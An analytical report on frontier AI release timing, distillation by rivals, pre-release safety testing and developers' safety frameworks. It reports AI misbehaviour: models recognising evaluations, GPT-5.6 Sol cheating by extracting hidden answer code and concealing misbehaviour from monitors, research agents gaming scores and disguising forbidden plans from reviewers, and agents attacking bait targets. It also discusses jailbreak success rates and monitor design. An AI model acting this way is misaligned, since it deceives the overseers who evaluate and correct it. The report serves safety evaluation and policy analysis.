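In distillation, a follower sends a stronger model many questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Epoch AI describes a test in which researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a model with 37 billion active parameters, to train smaller Qwen models. The one with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 97.3% for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, still scored 83.9% on MATH but only 28.9% on a harder test on which R1 scored 79.8%. This suggests that small models cannot learn everything the stronger model can do. Distilled models may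 also do well on the benchmarks their developers chose and worse on other tasks, and a follower still needs its own reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning in many settings.

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can save a follower several times its compute, but not ten times. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, is more specific. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that a sixteenfold compute advantage should give US companies a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for Chinese companies. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, halving it has the same effect as cutting the compute advantage from sixteenfold to fourfold, so distillation substitutes for about four times as much compute. This agrees with Epoch AI's guess, but both estimates rest on scarce evidence, including the same R1 experiments.

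Anthropic says that distillation takes place on a large scale. In February 2026 it reported 16 million exchanges with Claude by Chinese developers, about 13 million of them by MiniMax, and in September it reported a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba. Anthropic competes with these companies, and *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the issue to argue for tighter export controls. Several Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

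US companies have made it harder to collect useful outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of requests. ChinaTalk cites Anthropic's early estimate that this reduced the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99%. The remainder could still be enough. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, while about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. A 90% cut would leave 10 billion tokens, still above the R1 figure, but a 99% cut would leave only 1 billion. Rivals can also get around the defences through resellers in China, which offer access to Claude through foreign accounts. Some of these resellers sell their customers' conversations as training data. And users still see what Claude does when it edits files or runs tests, which helps rivals most in coding.

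A new model can also help rivals by proving that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less compute. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But rivals need only a credible announcement to learn this. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview when it restricted access to the model, so its rivals learned what was possible even though most of them could not use it.

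Published methods help followers more directly, but a developer can release a model without explaining how it built it. Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture or training methods of Claude Fable 5. Published methods also help leaders. A leader with ten times as many chips can copy a good idea from a Chinese paper, and if both sides use it, the compute gap between them stays the same.

Releasing a model can also put commercial pressure on rivals that copy nothing from it. A strong new product attracts customers, and competitors may respond by releasing their own models sooner. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own racing induces others to race. In the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 came out within 37 days of each other. This could reflect such a reaction, or the three companies may have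 happened to finish at about the same time. A company that waits also faces commercial pressure. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches.

### The research limits on Claude Fable 5

Competitors can also use a released model in their research. If the model speeds up Anthropic's research, a competitor with paid access to it can get some of the same speedup. Anthropic tried to prevent this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

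At first, Anthropic made the model give worse answers to requests about building highly capable AI, without telling users. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the method, based on the model's system card. Classifiers flagged requests about subjects such as pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for large training runs and AI chip design. Anthropic could then alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal signals to steer its behaviour or apply a small amount of extra training that made it less effective.

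Developers and researchers objected strongly, especially to the secrecy. Dean W. Ball, an AI policy analyst, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade research help without telling the user. A researcher unaware of the limit could blame a failed experiment on the idea rather than the assistant. Anthropic soon changed the rule. Fable 5 now either refuses such requests or passes them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user learns which.

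The Batch still objected to the revised limit because it stops customers from building products that compete with Anthropic's. It compared this to Microsoft forbidding the use of Windows to develop rival software. Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep its best research assistant from competitors, as well as a safety reason to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced the limit.

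The limit probably slowed rivals only a little. They could still use Opus 4.8, which was four points behind Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, and they had models of their own. Rivals therefore lost only Fable 5's advantage over the next best assistant, which is much less than the whole benefit of AI in research. A classifier can also miss AI research, because much of it looks like ordinary programming.

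### What reaches rivals without a release

A rival could erase a developer's lead almost immediately by stealing its model. The AI Futures Project considers US companies far from secure against a determined state. If so, a company that races ahead and keeps its model internal may only be creating something more valuable to steal. The group argues that slowing down while rapidly improving security could give the US a larger lead at the most dangerous capability levels than moving at full speed would.

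Researchers who change jobs also bring knowledge of which experiments worked and which failed, and ideas spread in private conversation. Epoch AI doubts that this closes much of the gap, because researchers move in both directions and the richest companies can pay the most. Companies that sell training data and practice tasks for reinforcement learning spread progress too. According to ChinaTalk, frontier developers pay high prices for the newest material, and sellers often offer it to more buyers at much lower prices some months later.

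A developer can use an unreleased model to help build its successor, so AI capabilities can keep advancing while the public sees nothing new. Epoch AI expects that leading companies may extend their lead this way, even if the gap in computing power stays the same, because they can run more copies of the best models. Once they release the successor, however, followers can learn from a stronger model than the one the companies withheld.

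### How much catch-up a withheld release would prevent

ChinaTalk argues that US companies could hold their models back longer without losing ground to China, because Chinese companies would have to wait just as long for new models to learn from. IFP's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that every leading US company keeps each finished model from outside users for *h* months, and that distillation is the only help Chinese companies get. They would then trail the finished US models by

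*lag* = min(6.5 + *h*, 13) months.

Holding a model back for three months would lengthen the lag from 6.5 to 9.5 months. Holding it back for 6.5 months would lengthen the lag to 13 months, and waiting longer would not lengthen it further, because the Chinese companies would already be working entirely on their own. In both examples, Chinese models would still come out 6.5 months after the US companies released theirs. Each month of waiting beyond 6.5 months would shorten that gap by a month.

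The AI Futures Project reaches a similar figure by judgement. It estimates that the US currently leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped. Help from the US therefore saves China about four to eight months. But stopping development would also deprive China of new US algorithms to copy and new models to steal, so withholding only releases would slow China less.

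Withholding models can delay Chinese developers for long only if US companies do it together. If one company withholds a model and a competitor releases an equally good one three months later, Chinese developers can distil the competitor's model. The first company has then delayed them by three months at most, even if it withholds its own model for a year.

Withholding a release would probably do very little to stop other US companies from catching up. They have comparable computing power and strong models of their own, and their main reason to copy would be to save a few months. In October 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Claude Mythos from February to June, as quoted by Tech Trenches, so its rivals evidently kept improving without general access to the model. However, he gave no measurement and has an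 interest in showing how much Anthropic gave up by being cautious.

Half is therefore close to an upper limit on how much of Chinese developers' catch-up comes from US releases, and the limit is now lower because stronger defences against distillation let them copy less from a release than when IFP made its estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the lag of Chinese models, estimated in September at three to six months, could grow to nine as the defences took effect. But the US had tightened the rules on renting chips abroad during the same months, and Zhipu AI had reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips, so even if the lag does reach nine months, it will be hard to say how much of the increase came from the defences.

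## What safety work comes before a release, and how long does it take?

Safety work shortens a developer's lead only when a finished model has to wait for it. Developers can do some of the work before training starts and much of it during training, but they still have to check the final version and fix any problems found late. Outside testers also usually start near the end. Most documented testing periods since late 2024 have lasted between three working days and three weeks.

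### From the first tests to the final version

Capability evaluations show whether a model is close to a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Most of Anthropic's are "rule-out" tests, in which a low score shows that the model lacks the dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove that it has it. Automated tests of this kind can run on every snapshot, but trials with people take longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. Several experts then graded each report.

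Developers rely more on these slower methods as models get stronger. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and Anthropic's automated biology tests could no longer rule out the next threshold, so the company relied mainly on human trials and experts. The length of a trial can also affect its result. In a trial on virus protocols, experts made an average of 6.6 critical errors when they had three days with Opus 4.6, and 5.6 when they had four days with the older Opus 4.5.

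Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives users or sabotages its work. Anthropic had an AI auditor hold about 2,400 simulated conversations with Opus 4.6 and score them. It also collected reports from employees already using the model. Automated audits are quick, but thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of the results come from Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Anthropic also acknowledged that its staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that was testing it. A misaligned model could use such access to distort its own results, though Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6.

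Outside testers check the developer's findings and bring expertise it may lack. They include the government institutes AISI and CAISI, as well as METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) and SecureBio (which specialises in biosecurity). CAISI focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Developers sometimes invite individual researchers too. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* offered them access to the company's next models to design new evaluations, but said this would not replace formal testing.

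Developers also build safeguards and have people attack them, which is known as red-teaming. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that a Microsoft team of more than 70 experts spent several weeks attacking successive versions of GPT-5. Another team spent two weeks on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its team was not independent.

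How long a fix takes depends on where the fault lies. A developer can adjust a classifier without touching the model, but changing how the model behaves usually requires more post-training. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, Anthropic's auditor got it to write instructions in a spreadsheet for making mustard gas. Such lapses were much rarer in text conversations, and Opus 4.5 had the same weakness. Anthropic suspected that its usual alignment training works less well when the model operates a computer, and a few days of extra work would probably not change that. Anthropic documented the problem and released the model.

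After a fix, the developer has to test again, because curing one failure can make another worse, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out. If each round of fixing and retesting takes *r* days and the retest turns up a new problem with probability *q*, the expected time is

*r* / (1 − *q*).

If each round takes one week and *q* is one half, the developer should expect two weeks of work, with a one-in-eight chance of needing more than three. A developer that schedules only one round will often have to choose between postponing the release and accepting a known fault.

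### What can start before the model is finished

| Step | Possible before the model is finished | Has to wait for the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Designing tests, recruiting experts, testing snapshots | Checking that the final version is no more capable than the snapshots |
| Behavioural testing | Writing scenarios, auditing snapshots, reviewing training data | Repeating the audit |
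| Outside testing | Arranging access, preparing tests, studying a snapshot | Confirming that the findings still apply |
| Safeguards | Building classifiers and attacking them on an older model | Attacking the complete system |
| Fixing | Changing the training data and the later stages of training | Repairing faults that appear late |
| Retesting | Automating the tests | Everything else |

Red-teaming and human trials take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran them for Claude Opus 4.5 on an earlier snapshot of the model. It then compared the automated test scores of the snapshot and the released model and concluded that the two were equally capable.

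If testing starts early, the released model may differ from the one tested. AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.5, and the final version refused harmless requests somewhat less often and mentioned being tested somewhat more often than the snapshot did. Anthropic saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage, AISI's main concern. Different snapshots can also be strongest in different fields, so Anthropic bases its capability assessment on the highest score any snapshot achieved. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* notes that METR also assessed the risk from modest further development before release, which gives its conclusion some margin if the model improves after the test.

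### How long outside testers get

A tester can have access to a model for longer than it spends testing it. The table separates the two wherever the developer or tester has published enough detail. Most of the figures come from miclchen, who compiled them from system cards and METR reports with AI help and spot-checked the results. Anthropic's system cards confirm AISI's figures for the two Opus models, and METR confirms that it received GPT-4.5 a week before release.

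| Model and release | Tester | Access | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before release | 6 months, according to people involved |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | From 9 days before release | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Not stated |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | About 1 week for most of the work |
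| o3, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | From 4 weeks before release | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | From 7 days before release | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | From 15 days before release | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | From 11 days before release | 8 days |
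| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | At least 2 to 3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Not stated | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | Not stated | Not stated |

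The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days, since three weeks contain 15 of them. Counting calendar days can make a test look longer than it was. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, but only six were weekdays. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's reports on the two latest models, each dated the day its model launched, but nobody has published how long METR had to test them.

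The testing periods in the table do not shorten steadily. METR had about a week with the models of early 2025 and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer. The shortest periods were for Claude Opus 4.6, where other testers had narrower tasks. AISI, for example, looked only for sabotage of safety research. Many developers never disclose how long outsiders had, so the published cases may not be typical.

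Two published standards call for more time than most of these testers had. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, an evaluation standard from the same year, says that assessing substantially novel systems often takes at least that long. METR got access to GPT-5 about 20 business days before release, but its work took three weeks, or 15 business days. AISI's work on Opus 4.6 took three business days. Both standards cover evaluation in general, not just outside testing, so a developer whose outside testers had less time may still have met them if its own testing took longer.

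A developer could also argue that a model only slightly better than its predecessor is not substantially novel, and that testers can reuse most of their earlier work. This argument is reasonable for a small update but much less so for a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. If a company releases a major model every two months, 20 business days are nearly half the time between releases. Outside testers get a few days, which thezvi considers too short.

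The US executive order of 2 June 2026 also includes a 30-day period, but as a maximum. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials must design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their models for "up to 30 days before release to trusted partners". The framework covers only models whose cyber capabilities exceed a threshold that the government sets through classified tests, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. The 30 days end when the release to trusted partners begins, so the general release could come later. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for this period.

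Later that month, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launch. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the model as a limited preview to a small group of partners, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). It planned a general release in the following weeks. A voluntary arrangement can therefore still delay wider access.

### What the testers say

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) summarizes the report, which drew on eight people, some OpenAI staff and others outside testers. They said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, and some had less than a week for o3. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and they found some of its concerning capabilities only after two months. One person who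 tested o3 called the change "a recipe for disaster". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

At least one tester had more than a few days, since METR had three weeks with o3. Testing tools had also improved since 2022, so some of the same work may have become faster. But if dangerous abilities can take two months to find, none of the later periods in the table would have been long enough to find them.

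Testers made similar complaints in July 2026, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some said they now had days with a model instead of weeks. Several testers often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit, so even a week of access may not be enough for a large evaluation. Costs have risen too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a company had asked his firm for a harder hacking test built on unpublished software flaws. A single flaw of this kind can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them.

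Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short testing periods and limited access to the arrangement being voluntary. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill have little power to demand more time. METR also needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before it could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR (2026) says that their review did not change its conclusions.

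The kind of access evaluators get matters as well as its length. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better methods had made the GPT-5 evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final version, a version without safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning and information about incidents inside OpenAI. Evaluators may learn more from a week with all of this than from a month with the public product.

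### What short testing periods cost

Apollo Research received a first snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before its release on 5 February, and a second on 26 January. Its preliminary tests found no serious misalignment, but the model often said it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it would learn little more without substantial new experiments and that these would take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. It stressed that its work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

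In other cases, testers published a result but could not say how far it understated the model's abilities. METR found that o1-preview did no better than the best public models, but could not confidently set an upper limit on its abilities. Scores had risen substantially after a little work on the software that lets the model act as an agent, and METR thought it could have fixed many of the remaining failures. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR tested o3 with only simple agent software and expected more effort to produce higher scores. Hurried testing is likely to make a model look safer than it is, because testers are more likely to miss an ability than to report one the model lacks.

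Some of the work now happens after release. Anthropic published its report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6 five days after the model came out. METR, which lists its review of that report in *Featured Research*, published the review on 12 March, five weeks after release. If the review had found a serious error, customers would already have been using the model for more than a month.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, three days after releasing it, because the model had become sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. Running the same tests for longer would probably not have changed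 the decision. OpenAI would have had to design a new test or give more weight to the testers' impressions.

### Why more time does not solve test recognition

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. During its three days with Opus 4.6, AISI examined how well the model could tell tests from real use. Shown one conversation of each kind, Opus 4.6 picked out the test 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shown a single test conversation, Opus 4.6 recognised it 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without a prompt in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so counting such remarks would have suggested that the problem was shrinking.

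A simple model shows why longer testing does not help with this. Let *s* be the share of tests that a model recognises, *a* the rate at which it misbehaves in those, and *b* the rate at which it misbehaves when it believes the situation is real. The rate that the tester measures is

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of situations it believes are real and never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 45.5% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is about 0.55%. If it recognises 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.05%. Running ten times as many tests would make the 0.05% estimate more precise, but it would still be far below 1%. Assuming that the model never misbehaves in tests it recognises is pessimistic, since a model may recognise a test and still behave as usual.

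More tests help to find rare behaviour that the model does not hide. If a behaviour never occurs in *n* independent tests, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. That limit is about one in 800 for 2,400 conversations and one in 8,000 for 24,000, provided that the tests resemble real use.

Cheating is another problem that more time alone does not solve. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR estimated its time horizon at about 11 hours when counting cheating as failure, 71 hours when excluding those attempts, and more than 270 hours when counting them as success. METR considered none of these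 estimates reliable. With more time, METR could have fixed some of the tasks, but repeating the existing ones would not have settled which estimate to believe.

Better tests take research, which can begin long before a particular model is ready. For Opus 4.5, AISI built simulated coding sessions that models had difficulty distinguishing from real ones, at least on harmless tasks. Anthropic tries to suppress a model's internal signals that it is being tested and then repeats the audit. Developers can also watch how a model behaves in daily use inside the company. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving and trying to conceal it. But if a later model showed fewer such problems, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks traditional testing before release cannot settle whether that has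 happened, because answering the question requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Can AI speed up the fixing?

Once there is a reliable test for a fault, AI can already do much of the search for a fix. In August 2026 Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, had AI agents look for ways to correct ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes and then saw the score. The agents could not copy a stronger model's behaviour or train on the test questions.

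For each benchmark, the score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closed:

*gap closed* = (*new score* − *old score*) / (1 − *old score*).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. For each failure, the researchers took the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by fixing only one. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

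For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the gains held up in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after a test, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

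A second experiment came closer to a real release. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The best solution needed only about 2,400 training examples. The result suggests that a developer could search for a fix to a known fault within days. It does not show that 60 hours can replace Anthropic's full alignment training, because the score covered only the ten failures and Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that same score.

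The agents need supervision too. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance, and in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get the reviewer's approval. None of these attempts was included in the reported results, but the researchers warn that an agent that tried harder to get a high score could tamper with the scoring or hide its cheating better.

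Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their method depends on quick, trustworthy scores, which developers cannot get for failures they don't know about or from tests that models recognise. Some serious failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, so each attempt at a fix would take days to check. The researchers expect that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because developers get feedback on capability more easily.

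## How do developers decide how much safety work a given capability needs?

Developers' published frameworks tie safety work to what a model can do. If a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place before the company takes the next step. The new model may be delayed very little if the company already built those safeguards for an earlier model, but if they don't exist yet, the company has to build and test them first.

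METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one in September of that year. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for stopping a release, and eight for stopping development. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each company still writes its own thresholds.

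### Current thresholds at three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and "Critical" when it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards before releasing a High model, and also during development for a Critical one, even if it never plans to release the model.

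The table simplifies the wording of OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's version dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, however, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it.

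| Field, developer and level | If the model can … | … the developer's framework calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber: OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse before release; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| Cyber: OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security of a Critical standard |
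| Cyber: Anthropic | No threshold | – |
| Cyber: Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Security level 2+; a safety case before external release |
| Biological and chemical: OpenAI, High | Give people with basic training meaningful help to create known threats | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse before release |
| Biological and chemical: OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production of a biological threat without human help | The same halt as for cyber |
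| Biological and chemical: Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, rewards for reported weaknesses, and security controls |
| Biological and chemical: Anthropic, new weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need | At least the same protections for a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on early detection |
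| Biological and chemical: Google DeepMind | Help groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Security level 2+; a safety case before external release |
| AI research: OpenAI, High | Help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | High-standard security |
| AI research: OpenAI, Critical | Fully automate AI research, or bring a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The same halt as for cyber |
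| AI research: Anthropic | Replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or plausibly account for a doubling of the pace of progress | Logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, ambitious security research, and outside review of risk reports |
| AI research: Google DeepMind, acceleration | Substantially accelerate AI progress compared with historical rates | Security level 3; a safety case before external release or high-risk internal use |
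| AI research: Google DeepMind, automation | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Security level 4; a safety case as above |

Google DeepMind's security levels follow a scale from the research institute RAND, on which a higher number means protection against stronger attackers. The levels are recommendations, and the company can accept less security, for instance if similar models elsewhere are no better protected.

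GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and it commits to following the recommendations only under conditions that depend on its rivals. For the AI research threshold, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither state-backed users nor the company's most privileged staff could use the model to cause a catastrophe, but its own plan does not guarantee this.

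According to METR, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy covered threats including cyber operations, but the current version has no cyber threshold. Anthropic still restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its cyber skills, so a company can restrict a model even when no threshold in its policy requires it to.

### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

When a model has crossed a threshold, the developer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, staff list the ways in which the model could cause severe harm, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure them and how well they must work. They also estimate the residual risk, which is the risk left once the safeguards are in place. For misuse, a simple version is

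*residual risk = number of attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance of then causing harm × size of the harm*

The companies assess similar factors, although they do not prescribe this formula. Google DeepMind, for example, considers how many people will have access, how well the safeguards work and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. Developers can directly test the chance of getting past the safeguards. They know much less about how many people will try and how many of those would succeed.

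During red-teaming, experts record how much skill and time they need to bypass the safeguards. A trick that works on one question matters much less than a universal jailbreak, which works on many harmful requests. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends safeguards that are hard to bypass reliably for long. For new weapons, it recommends safeguards that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to bypass in this way. The testers' effort is an imperfect guide because a public release exposes the safeguards to far more people than any test does, and one of them may share a method that works.

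A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Each claim in it rests on narrower claims and finally on evidence. For example, a developer might claim that criminals cannot use its model for a serious cyberattack, and support this by showing that the model refuses such requests and that monitors stop the rest. If the monitors turn out to miss many requests, a reader can see that the main claim no longer holds. Google DeepMind requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical level, and OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside users.

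It becomes harder to argue that a model is safe as models improve. A developer can defend a weak model by showing that it lacks a dangerous ability, which may take only a few tests. If the model has the ability, the developer must show that criminals cannot access it and that the model will not use it on its own. A small gain in capability can therefore create a lot of new safety work. Anthropic expects that once AI can automate research, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind the safety argument, so the developer will also have to consider whether they manipulated the evidence.

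Developers rely on judgement at every step. OpenAI treats test scores as one part of the evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI then requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, while Google DeepMind requires safeguards that bring it to an "acceptable level". Neither company defines these terms numerically. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally omit how certain the company must be, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

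### GPT-6 Astra: 27 days from warning to release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical cyber level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level after several days of tests and expert assessments. It tightened network access and protection of the model's weights, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security rules. It also introduced monitors that read the model's reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, including during training, and could trigger a response to interrupt risky activity.

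Constantin estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required for as long as it runs. If that applied to a ten-week job on a fixed number of chips, the job would take twelve weeks.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

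OpenAI had meanwhile trained Astra to refuse forbidden cyber requests more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%, so the share that the model itself let through fell from 41% to 8.5%. That is a large improvement, but a person can try more than once. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight attempts worked would be

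1 − 0.915^8 ≈ 0.51.

OpenAI therefore adds classifiers, monitoring across conversations and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. If each failed attempt had a 50% chance of getting the account shut, someone who kept trying would succeed before losing the account only about 16% of the time (0.085 / (1 − 0.915 × 0.5)), though they might open another.

OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions by adding bait targets to the hardest tasks from the evaluation during which its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, when an automatic reviewer rejected an action, Astra never tried to get around the decision.

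OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September and at first limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

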